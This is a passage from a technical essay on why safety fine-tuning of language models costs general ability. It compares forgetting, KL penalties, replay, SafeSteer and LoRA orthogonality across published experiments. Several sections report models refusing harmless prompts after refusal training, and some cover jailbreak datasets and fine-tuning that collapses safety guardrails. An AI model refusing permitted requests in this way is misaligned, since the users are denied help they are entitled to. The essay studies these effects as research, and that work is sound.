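Even so, STAR-1 did not measurably harm that model. Its average reasoning score was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after STAR-1 and 64.4% after ThinkSafe. But when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, the score fell by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model was weaker at reasoning than Qwen, so Qwen may have learned some of its faults as well as its style. Training on unfamiliar text can evidently do serious damage, but perplexity alone does not predict when it will.

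Very few examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each dataset, and its safety score rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, most of the other 990 or so examples in each dataset change the weights without adding much safety. However, they do not report reasoning scores for these models, which refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

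### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue more generally that forgetting is linked to how far training moves a model's outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their ability on six unrelated tests than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

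To look for the reason, they built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to recognise items of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit that matched. For a 4, the correct answers were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the change in internal activity explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the correct digit labels closest to the network's existing outputs, which caused even less forgetting than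 reinforcement learning.

An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, refuses in its usual reasoned way 38% of the time and refuses in one curt line 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples these responses and, if it rewards both kinds of refusal equally, raises them in proportion. The nearest model that always refuses gives 95% reasoned refusals and 5% curt ones. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

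ln(1/0.40) = 0.92

Fine-tuning on curt refusals alone trains towards a model with a KL divergence of ln(1/0.02), or 3.91, from the starting model. This is more than four times the divergence of the first model, although both refuse every time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward, idealised reinforcement learning reaches the fully successful model closest to the start, among those it can represent. Real networks do not meet the conditions of the proof exactly. The proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although its direction still explained 93% of the variation in the digit experiment.

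None of these experiments involved safety training. A model that usually complies with harmful prompts has to change its responses to them a lot to become safe, so even the safe model closest to the original may be some distance from it.

### Fresh text and lower learning rates

A model can forget even when it trains on familiar text, such as answers it wrote beforehand. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, and its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. The average fell by 28.9 points after training on answers from a 70-billion-weight model, and by only 0.3 points after reinforcement learning.

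The difference seems to arise because reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes. In experiments on Qwen models, Chen and colleagues removed most of the forgetting by having the model write new answers at the start of each epoch. Dropping the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually had little effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports more forgetting when a model trains on answers from its initial version than when it trains on answers from its current version. Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. These results are a problem for the simplest version of the data explanation.

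Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, argue that earlier comparisons changed too many things at once. They trained small models to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token, and separately varied which model wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made much less difference than the learning rate. With one direction of KL divergence, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the lower rate as at the higher one.

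Xie and colleagues used the higher of these rates in their main experiments. A lower rate might have prevented some of the loss without any rewriting, although learning rates do not transfer exactly between models. However, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning at a low rate did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. A full set of probabilities gives a model more to learn from per token than a single written answer does, which may be why the models in the later study could learn at the lower rate.

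### SafeSteer and its fifty safety tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, train a model on its own current text and also narrow what it has to learn. They first make a "teacher" by adding a refusal direction to the model's internal activity, after which it refuses almost everything, harmless or not. They then compare its word probabilities with the original model's to find the 50 tokens that the added direction favours most, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". Finally, the model being trained responds to 100 harmful prompts, and the loss compares it with the teacher on those tokens alone:

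loss = Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

The sum covers the 50 tokens at each position in the response. The table shows the average share of harmful answers across seven sets of prompts and the average score across five general tests. The mixed-data method uses DPO on equal amounts of helpfulness and safety preference data.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | Mixed data | NSPO | SafeSteer | General score: before | Mixed data | NSPO | SafeSteer |
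|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 71.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 68.9 | 61.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 63.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer lost less than one point of general ability on every model, without any general training data. But these models already refused most harmful prompts, and on Llama 3 8B there was hardly any safety gain that could have reduced general ability. The comparison with NSPO is also doubtful. Niu and colleagues reported that NSPO roughly halved harmful answers on SORRY-Bench for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but it had no effect on either model in tests by Li and colleagues.

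Without restricting the loss to 50 tokens, the average score on a mathematics test and a coding test was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower. But the restriction applies only to the loss, so training could still change weights that the model uses for other tasks. Using few prompts and the model's own text may have helped preserve its abilities as much as the restriction did. None of the benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound alarming, which is a notable gap because the teacher refuses everything.

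### Replay and KL penalties

Developers can also keep the safety examples as they are and add a requirement that the model behave as before on other prompts. Replay and KL penalties can both do this. Niu and colleagues dropped the usual penalty because it works against safety training, but a penalty that covers only separate, harmless prompts avoids that problem:

loss = safety loss + λ × KL divergence on harmless prompts

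If the original model wrote the answers to those prompts, the penalty is close to replay. Replay trains the model to repeat the words in those answers, while the penalty also preserves the probabilities the original model gave to alternative words. Lee and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-0.6B. The average reasoning score fell from 45.0% to 44.0% with replay and rose to 45.5% with the penalty. The average safety failure rate, which counts both harmful answers and needless refusals, fell from 48.2% before training to 29.7% with replay and 26.4% with the penalty.

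The source of the replayed text may matter too. Li and colleagues tested mixed preference data from an existing dataset, and training on it lowered Qwen2.5 7B's AlpacaEval score from 96% to 59%. This fits the view that unfamiliar text harms general ability, although poorly chosen DPO settings could have had the same effect.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared data mixing, KL penalties, representation constraints and gradient projection as ways to protect a model's good behaviour while it learned something else. This is the reverse of the alignment tax. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects, using about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned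 the medical task less well. The two best trade-offs came from DPO and from a KL penalty on the same examples.

In the other experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became better at arithmetic but more likely to agree with users who were wrong. The protective examples corrected mistakes about capital cities. Here gradient projection gave the best balance, and the KL penalty and a penalty on changes to internal representations also looked promising. The results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

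Keeping good behaviour from a few examples may be a different problem from keeping mathematical ability. Still, the experiments give no reason to expect one method to work best in every case. Protection was strongest on subjects close to the protective examples, so a narrow set of examples protects other subjects less well.

### Conflict between safety and helpfulness

Some loss of helpfulness would remain even with perfectly familiar text and no interference between different requests. A locksmith and a burglar might use the same words to ask how to open a particular lock. The model receives identical text from both, so it has to treat them alike. If training rewards refusal, the locksmith doesn't get an answer either.

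The linear unit makes the conflict explicit. Suppose the safety objective asks for −1 on this request, the helpfulness objective asks for +1, and the developers give them weights of w and 1 − w. The unit's output y then minimises

w(y + 1)² + (1 − w)(y − 1)²

which gives y = 1 − 2w. Between −1 and +1, any improvement on one objective makes the other worse. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projecting the safety gradient away from the helpfulness gradient would leave nothing, and the unit would learn no safety at all. Developers have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, or give the model more information about who is asking.

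No sensible safety rule requires a model to refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process. The mix of training examples can reduce such mistaken refusals. When Xie and colleagues trained a model on all of R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 44% after training on ten harmful examples from the same dataset.

Conflicting objectives also cannot explain why a model gets worse at algebra, since nobody wants it to refuse algebra problems. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DirectRefusal raised Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.8% to 32%, while its average reasoning score fell only from 74.5% to 74.3%. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that removing borderline refusals from the training data made models much safer, but their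 loss on GSM8K stayed similar. Refusing too much and reasoning badly can therefore have separate causes, even when the same training produces both.

### How unfamiliar text could cause interference

Supporters of the interference explanation can accept most of this evidence. In the formula that Lu and colleagues used, one example's effect on another depends on the error as well as the overlap, and unfamiliar text increases the error. The familiar text's perplexity of 1.55 means that the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 0.65, which is about 0.35 short of 1. The unfamiliar text's perplexity of 7.35 means a probability of about 0.14, which is about 0.86 short. With the same overlap, each unfamiliar token would disturb other abilities about two and a half times as much as each familiar one.

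On this account, rewriting makes the updates smaller, but any damage they do still comes from their overlap with general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues leave this possibility open, naming interference between representations as one reason a large KL divergence might cause forgetting. In their digit experiment, training steps that produced a larger KL change were also more closely aligned with the direction that made the network worse at classifying clothing. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a language model's representations stayed much closer to the original after reinforcement learning (0.94, where 1 means identical) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.56).

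When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA and a lower learning rate, rewritten refusals raised safety to 98.7% with no loss of reasoning, while the original refusals left safety at 38.3%. This is harder to explain if unfamiliar text simply produces larger updates, because the original refusals should then have changed the model more. However, five of the eight scores for the model trained on the original refusals are identical to those from before training, so that run may have failed.

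An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling the size and direction of updates independently of the text. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same harmful prompts, with refusals in either its own words or another model's, matched for length and variety. They would train some copies normally and others with gradient projection. For one more copy, they would raise the learning rate on the model's own refusals until the updates matched those from the other model's refusals in total size and in overlap with general ability.

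| Training | Expected loss if overlapping updates cause the damage | Expected loss if unfamiliar text does harm in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar text, ordinary updates | Large | Large |
| Unfamiliar text, projected updates | Small | Large |
| Familiar text, ordinary updates | Small | Small |
| Familiar text, updates matched in size and overlap | Large | Small |

The last row is the most informative, because projection may also stop the model from learning the new style. Piskorz and colleagues saw forgetting at the higher learning rate even when the small model wrote the text itself. This gives some support to the interference prediction, but they did not measure overlap. Researchers would need to compare the copies at equal levels of safety, since a copy that has learned little from the training will also keep most of its general ability. They should also record the length of the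 model's reasoning, in case the model has only learned to stop reasoning early.

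## Whether more overlap means more forgetting

Even in the linear unit, more overlap between two requests can mean more damage or less, depending on the answers that the requests need. So even if interference causes the alignment tax, the abilities that overlap most with safety training won't necessarily fall the most. This is also a problem for the experiment with matched updates, which treats two updates of equal size and overlap as equally damaging.

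### Same answers and opposite answers

The unit in the Linux example had learned to answer +1 to x_A, so before any further training it answered c to x_B. Suppose x_B is now another harmless request, such as how to close a frozen window, and also needs +1. The unit's answer is too low by 1 − c. A full corrective step passes a fraction c of this correction on to x_A, whose answer moves by

c(1 − c)

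If x_B is the harmful request and needs −1, the correction is 1 + c. The answer to x_A then moves in the wrong direction by

c(1 + c)

| Cosine c | Correction to x_B, same answer | Disturbance to x_A, same answer | Correction to x_B, opposite answer | Disturbance to x_A, opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
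| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When both requests need the same answer, greater overlap means a larger share of the correction for x_B reaches x_A, but the correction itself is smaller because the unit already gets x_B partly right. The disturbance is therefore largest at a cosine of one half and disappears when the requests are identical. When the requests need opposite answers, greater overlap increases both the correction and the share that reaches x_A, so the disturbance keeps growing.

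The disturbance also does less harm when the answers agree. It raises the answer to x_A from 1 to at most 1.25, and the unit still complies. The increase would be a mistake only if the output were a quantity, such as a price.

This is why similar tasks can help or harm each other. Harmless requests that sound harmful follow the opposite-answer curve, because safety training trains the model to refuse where the user needs an answer. Mathematics is harder to place because refusals and solutions aren't opposites. They do begin with different words, though, so making one more likely after similar prompts makes the other less likely.

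### Similar tasks in image classifiers

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports seemingly contradictory results from networks that classify small photographs. In one experiment, a network first learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. It forgot less if it then learned two more kinds of object than if it learned two kinds of animal. In another experiment, a network learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, then trained on a new pair of either animals or objects. This time, its performance fell more on the old classes that resembled the new ones.

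They attribute the difference to the networks' representations. Training on objects alone doesn't push a network to represent animals differently from objects, so both new tasks overlap heavily with the old one, and the more similar task does less damage. The network that learned both types has to tell them apart, so it represents them differently, which protects the old animal classes while it learns new objects.

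They then varied the similarity gradually by blending the images and labels of a new task with those of the old one. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. But blending changed the labels along with the images. In the linear unit, the same procedure makes forgetting peak at intermediate blends even if the unblended requests have opposite correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is +1 for x_A and −1 for an orthogonal x_B. An even blend has a target of 0, but the unit outputs 0.5, and correcting this error changes its output for x_A by 0.5. Training on either unblended request leaves the output for x_A unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show that forgetting would fall again if the images became alike while their labels still conflicted.

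Ramasesh and colleagues also proved an upper limit on forgetting for a network in which only the last layer learns the new task. The limit is proportional to the overlap, as in the formula Lu and colleagues used, so there is no forgetting without overlap. But high overlap doesn't always cause forgetting. For example, if the new task repeats the old one, the overlap is complete and the network forgets nothing.

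To find where in a network forgetting arises, researchers trained three types of network on five classes of photograph and then on five others. Layers near the input hardly changed during the new task, while those near the output changed a lot. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their earlier weights restored much more of the old accuracy than resetting layers near the input. Replay and a penalty on changing weights that mattered for the old task both worked mainly by keeping the later layers stable. If language models behave similarly, a single measure of overlap for the whole network could miss a strong conflict in its later layers.

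### Features, rules and the time of measurement

With photographs, researchers have little control over how similar two tasks are. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, instead trained a small "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, which let them set the cosine between the teachers' input weights exactly. The student had a separate set of output weights for each teacher and enough units to learn both.

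Forgetting was again worst at intermediate cosines, but the pattern changed with time after the switch. When the teachers had identical input weights, the student's error on the old teacher rose quickly, then settled at a fairly low level. When the weights were orthogonal, the error stayed low for a while before rising.

They also varied the output weights, which determine how the network turns its internal features into answers. Forgetting just after the switch was fastest when the teachers' output weights were similar. Peak forgetting was lowest when the features were orthogonal and the output weights were identical, but forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical. The ranking of abilities by risk of forgetting could therefore differ between a short safety training run and a long one, even on the same data.

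Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived a formula for the error on the old task after a very wide network learns a new one:

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features. Rule similarity measures how similarly they map those features to answers. Tasks conflict most when they rely on the same features but map them to different answers.

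The two curves for the linear unit are special cases of this formula. With one example per task and a cosine of c, the relevant-feature similarity is c²(1 + c²)/2. The rule similarity is c³ if the answers agree and −c³ if they are opposite. The formula measures squared error, so it gives the square of c(1 − c) for matching answers and the square of c(1 + c) for opposite ones. At c = 0.8, the relevant-feature similarity is 0.52 in both cases, but forgetting is 0.03 for matching answers and 2.07 for opposite ones.

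They tested the formula by giving networks sets of photographs with random labels of +1, −1 or 0. They varied how many photographs the tasks shared, how many of the shared ones had a label other than 0, and how many of those labels changed sign between tasks. The formula predicted forgetting accurately, while the overall overlap of the input features did not. But they changed the sign of at most half the shared labels, so they did not test tasks with fully opposite rules.

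Shan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with tasks in which an animal classifies mixtures of odours. Two tasks can use nearly the same mixtures but conflict very little if a different odour determines the answer in each. Similarly, a safety prompt and a mathematics problem could have similar representations without interfering. Ponkshe and colleagues compared representation subspaces, which reflect only this overall overlap. Gradients probably predict interference better, because they also depend on the answer the model should give and how far its current output is from that answer.

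Low forgetting can also hide a failure to learn the new task. When Shan and colleagues gave each task its own output weights, the networks sometimes kept the old task perfectly and fitted every new training example, but could not generalise to other examples of the new task. This happened under a wider range of conditions when the tasks were less similar. In safety training, the equivalent would be a model that keeps its mathematics score and refuses every training prompt, but complies with new harmful requests.

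In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) found no statistically significant effect of task similarity by itself on forgetting when a program learned routes through one network of points and then another. Forgetting varied widely between trials. The program also kept a separate table entry for each position and move, so it had none of the overlapping representations that a neural network uses to generalise.

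### How spare capacity changes the curve

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the same change in task similarity can affect forgetting differently depending on how much spare capacity a model has. They analysed a linear model that learns one task and then a second task with the same answers, but with the inputs randomly rotated within a fraction *a* of the available dimensions. A larger *a* makes the tasks less similar.

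If the data occupy only a tiny part of the available space, the expected forgetting in the worst case is

a²(1 − a)²

This is again the square of the linear unit's curve for matching answers. Rotating a fraction a of a very large space leaves a cosine of about 1 − a between each old input and its new version, so forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity.

If the data already use every available direction, the result is

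2a

and forgetting simply increases as the tasks become less alike. The new task then determines all the weights, leaving no direction in which the old solution could survive. Lack of space also prevents unrelated inputs from being orthogonal. Two random directions in a plane are only 45° apart on average, counting the smaller angle between the lines.

Goldfarb and colleagues checked this by scrambling a central square of pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. In a network with layers 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square covered between about a third and three-quarters of the picture. With layers only 20 units wide, the peak was weaker, and scrambling the whole picture caused about as much forgetting as scrambling part of it.

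On the other hand, Ramasesh and colleagues found that width made little difference to forgetting in their image classifiers, even when the number of weights varied roughly tenfold. All their networks could fit the training images perfectly, so even the smallest may have had plenty of spare capacity.

It is unclear which case applies to a language model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a small model trained on a very large dataset may have too little capacity left to learn new information without overwriting the old. If so, orthogonal updates would be harder to find in small models with long initial training, and even unrelated abilities could suffer.

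### Shared components for truthfulness and refusal

In language models, most evidence of overlap comes from finding components that serve two purposes. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found components in Llama 3 8B that are involved in both false answers and refusals. They trained a small addition to the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions to get a direction that makes false answers more likely. They then pushed the model's internal activity in the opposite direction.

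A strong push raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 14.4% to 26.1%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.8% to 74.8%. With a gentler push, accuracy was 15.6% and the share of harmful answers was 2.2%.

To look for the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled the model's attention heads one at a time and measured the effect on false answers and refusals. Many heads contributed to both. When they suppressed the 20 heads most involved in both, the model answered many more harmful requests.

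However, the researchers had chosen these heads partly for their role in refusing, so suppressing them would weaken refusals even if they had nothing to do with false answers. A better control would suppress equally important refusal heads that play no part in false answers and compare the effects on truthfulness. The study also found overlap but didn't vary the amount, so it cannot show that more overlap causes more damage. And it measured how changing truthfulness affects safety, which is the reverse of the alignment tax.

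The researchers also used gradient projection to protect refusal features in the shared heads while training the model on common-sense questions. The model then gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 2.9% after ordinary LoRA training. Its average accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% after ordinary training. This suggests that the protected features matter for safety, but not that the damage depends on how much they overlap with other features.

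### Varying the similarity of safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, did vary the similarity between safety data and later training data, but they measured the loss of safety, not of general ability. They trained base versions of Llama 2 to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using safety examples whose representations were most similar to a later task's data, least similar to it, or selected at random. They then trained the models on that task and tested them on harmful prompts.

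The later tasks were 100 harmless requests for lists, 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the general instruction dataset Alpaca, and SAMSum, a set of conversations to summarise. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for models trained on 5,000 safety examples. The top row gives the average for the models prepared for the four tasks.

| Later training | 7B, most similar | 7B, random | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, random | 13B, least similar |
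|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Lists | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Hsiung and colleagues conclude that a model's safety is consistently less durable when its safety data is similar to the data used for later fine-tuning. The direction of the effect is fairly regular, as models with the least similar data were safer than those with the most similar data in 15 of 16 comparisons, including a further set of runs with 1,000 safety examples.

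The size of the effect is less convincing. The largest gap in the table, 10.3 points on SAMSum, comes from the 13-billion-weight models, and those with the least similar data were already about 6 points safer before the later training. On the other three tasks, later training narrowed that gap. The 7-billion-weight models are a fairer test because they started out almost equally safe, but their gaps were at most 5 points. The scores differ by multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so 5 points is about 15 answers.

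The exception also fits the interference explanation poorly. The opposite-answer curve should apply most clearly to the harmful examples, because they train the model to comply with the kind of request it had learned to refuse. Yet in the seven-billion-weight model, the least similar safety data protected slightly less well than the most similar data. The later training may have been so damaging that the choice of safety data hardly mattered.

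Choosing data by similarity probably also changes how varied it is. Safety examples that all resemble one task may cover fewer kinds of harmful request, which could make refusals easier to break even if the updates don't overlap. Comparing datasets that are equally varied but differ in similarity would separate the effect of overlap from the effect of variety.

Another experiment in the study suggests that similarity within the new data matters too. Training on 100 similar list requests damaged safety more than training on the 100 ordinary examples closest to a set of harmful ones, possibly because similar examples push the weights in similar directions. If each example's gradient has length 1 at the start of training, the sum of 100 gradients has length 10 if they are orthogonal and about 71 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5. Repetitive safety data, such as the one-line reasoning in DirectRefusal,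 could do extra damage to general ability in the same way.

### Predicting which abilities will fall

A search of the literature found no study that uses overlap measured before safety training to predict which abilities will decline. Cai, Wen and colleagues measured gradient conflict before training, but they used it to choose which attention heads to train, not to predict how much mathematics, coding and knowledge would each decline.

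In the closest test, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it did not (*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*). As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points. Training only on familiar facts caused no such fall, so the loss came from learning new information rather than from fine-tuning itself.

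They then invented facts whose subjects had either realistic names or random strings of characters as names. After learning that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The more facts with realistic names it learned, the more it forgot. With random strings, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

If the model had run out of capacity, or had learned to answer questions whether or not it knew the answer, a million new facts should have had the same effect with either kind of name. The results fit interference better, because Bergadena resembles Milan but the model has to learn a different country for it. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a simple model of memory in which forgetting grows with the overlap between new and stored facts. Random strings differ from names in other ways too, since they look unlike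 most ordinary text, but this is still the most direct evidence that overlap determines what a language model forgets.

A KL penalty relative to a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning reduced the loss to about 2 points. The model still learned almost as many new facts, and its representations of the untrained subjects drifted less. A penalty on outputs can therefore reduce interference without forcing the updates to be orthogonal.

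Safety training may not follow the same pattern, because a refusal is a general way of responding and not a fact about one subject. To find out, researchers could compute, just before safety training, the model's average gradient for the safety loss and for the loss on each of a dozen abilities. They could use the dot product of each ability's gradient with the safety gradient to predict which abilities will decline most, then compare that ranking with the actual declines after training. They should repeat the measurement during training, because *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that updates that start out orthogonal to sensitive directions can turn towards them.

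The forecast would also have to be more accurate than a simpler one based on the training data. If short refusals mainly teach a model to stop reasoning early, scores should fall most on problems that need the most working, whatever their gradients. If overlap causes the damage, scores should fall more on a short-answer test whose gradient strongly conflicts with that of safety training than on a mathematics test with long answers whose gradient is nearly orthogonal to it.

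## Whether low-rank training works because it is orthogonal

Several studies have compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on the same safety data. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA made chat models refuse harmful requests with little loss of general ability. They attribute this to LoRA's updates being nearly orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights. Their scores are good evidence that LoRA can help, but the evidence for their explanation is much weaker. In other experiments, LoRA did more damage than full-parameter fine-tuning.

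### Scores after refusal training

Their training data was about 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on these pairs alone. The jailbreak rows give the percentage of new jailbreaks that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and test | Before | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
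| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreaks | 40.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | 18.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH-500 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B, jailbreaks | 56.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

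The largest drops in score probably don't reflect lost knowledge. Llama scored 9.3% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The marking program accepted an answer only if it began with the right letter, and Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless requests. Full-parameter DPO also cut Llama's MMLU score, to 11.8%, but left its MATH-500 score unchanged at 45.8%.

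The drop in Qwen's MATH-500 score is harder to attribute to refusals. Adding 12,000 general examples to full-parameter training brought the score back only to 61.4% and raised the share of successful jailbreaks to 16%. LoRA preserved more mathematical ability and was safer than full-parameter training with the added examples.

Some of LoRA's advantage may come from learning less. With DPO, for example, 29% of jailbreaks still worked on Qwen after LoRA training, compared with 16% after full-parameter training. But supervised fine-tuning made Llama almost equally safe with LoRA and with full-parameter training, and LoRA did far less damage. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, LoRA lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and full-parameter training lowered it by 15.4.

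### The case for orthogonality

LoRA usually changed the weights more than full-parameter training did, so smaller updates cannot explain these results. Compared with full-parameter training, it also moved the model's representations of jailbreaks more and its representations of harmless requests less. Mou and colleagues concluded that the direction of the update must matter.

To compare directions, they used singular value decomposition to find the eight input directions that each original weight matrix amplifies most and the eight that its update amplifies most. They computed the cosine between each direction in one set and each in the other, and used the largest as the similarity. In the matrices with the highest similarity, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full-parameter training.

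They argue that if the two sets of directions are orthogonal, the update has no effect on the inputs that the original weights respond to. But a weight matrix usually responds to every input direction to some extent, so no update can be orthogonal to all of them. The measurement covers eight of the 3,584 directions in Qwen2.5-7B. These eight are the ones the weights amplify most, which are not necessarily the ones that mathematics problems or ordinary requests occupy. NSPO and gradient projection memory avoid this problem by collecting the actual inputs.

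The measure also ignores how much of the update lies along each direction. When Mou and colleagues compared more directions than the LoRA update had, similarity rose sharply, although the extra directions carried none of the update. Full-parameter updates, by contrast, spread over many more than eight directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained a 14-billion-weight reasoning model to refuse and measured how widely the update spread in each matrix. Based on their figures, the eight strongest directions can hold at most about a fifth of the update's squared size in most layers. A similarity of 0.4 may therefore describe only a small part of what full-parameter training does.

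### How much similarity to expect by chance

For two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or 0.0167. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven weight matrices in each, and comparing eight directions with eight gives 64 cosines per matrix, or 12,544 in all. The largest of that many random cosines is typically about 4.1 standard deviations from zero:

4.1 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.07

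A similarity below 0.1 is therefore close to what a random update would give. The LoRA update may differ from the few directions in the comparison only by chance, rather than because safety training changes a special part of the model.

LoRA's design makes this likely. Its input directions come from the matrix A, which starts out random. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *LoRA Without Regret* that the optimiser Adam moves each entry of A by about the learning rate at each step. For Qwen, the entries start at up to 0.017 in size. At Mou and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00001, an entry would need about 1,700 steps in the same direction to move that far. Three epochs of their data in batches of 16 would take about 760 steps, so A could keep much of its random starting direction.

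Random input directions would not protect the benign request in the Linux example. If A stays random and training changes only B, the unit receives the eight numbers in Ax instead of x. Random projection preserves overlap on average, so if the two requests have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the benign one still receives about four-fifths of the correction meant for the harmful one. So an update can be nearly orthogonal to the original weights' main directions and still make the model refuse harmless requests.

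### Comparison with finance and code

The best evidence for the orthogonality account comes from comparing safety training with training on other subjects. Mou and colleagues trained one LoRA update for Llama 3.1 on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 coding examples. Both updates were more similar to the original weights than the safety update was, and both reduced general ability more.

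All three updates started from random directions, so chance cannot easily explain the difference. Training must have moved the finance and coding updates towards the original model's main directions. The more similar an update was to those directions, the greater the damage.

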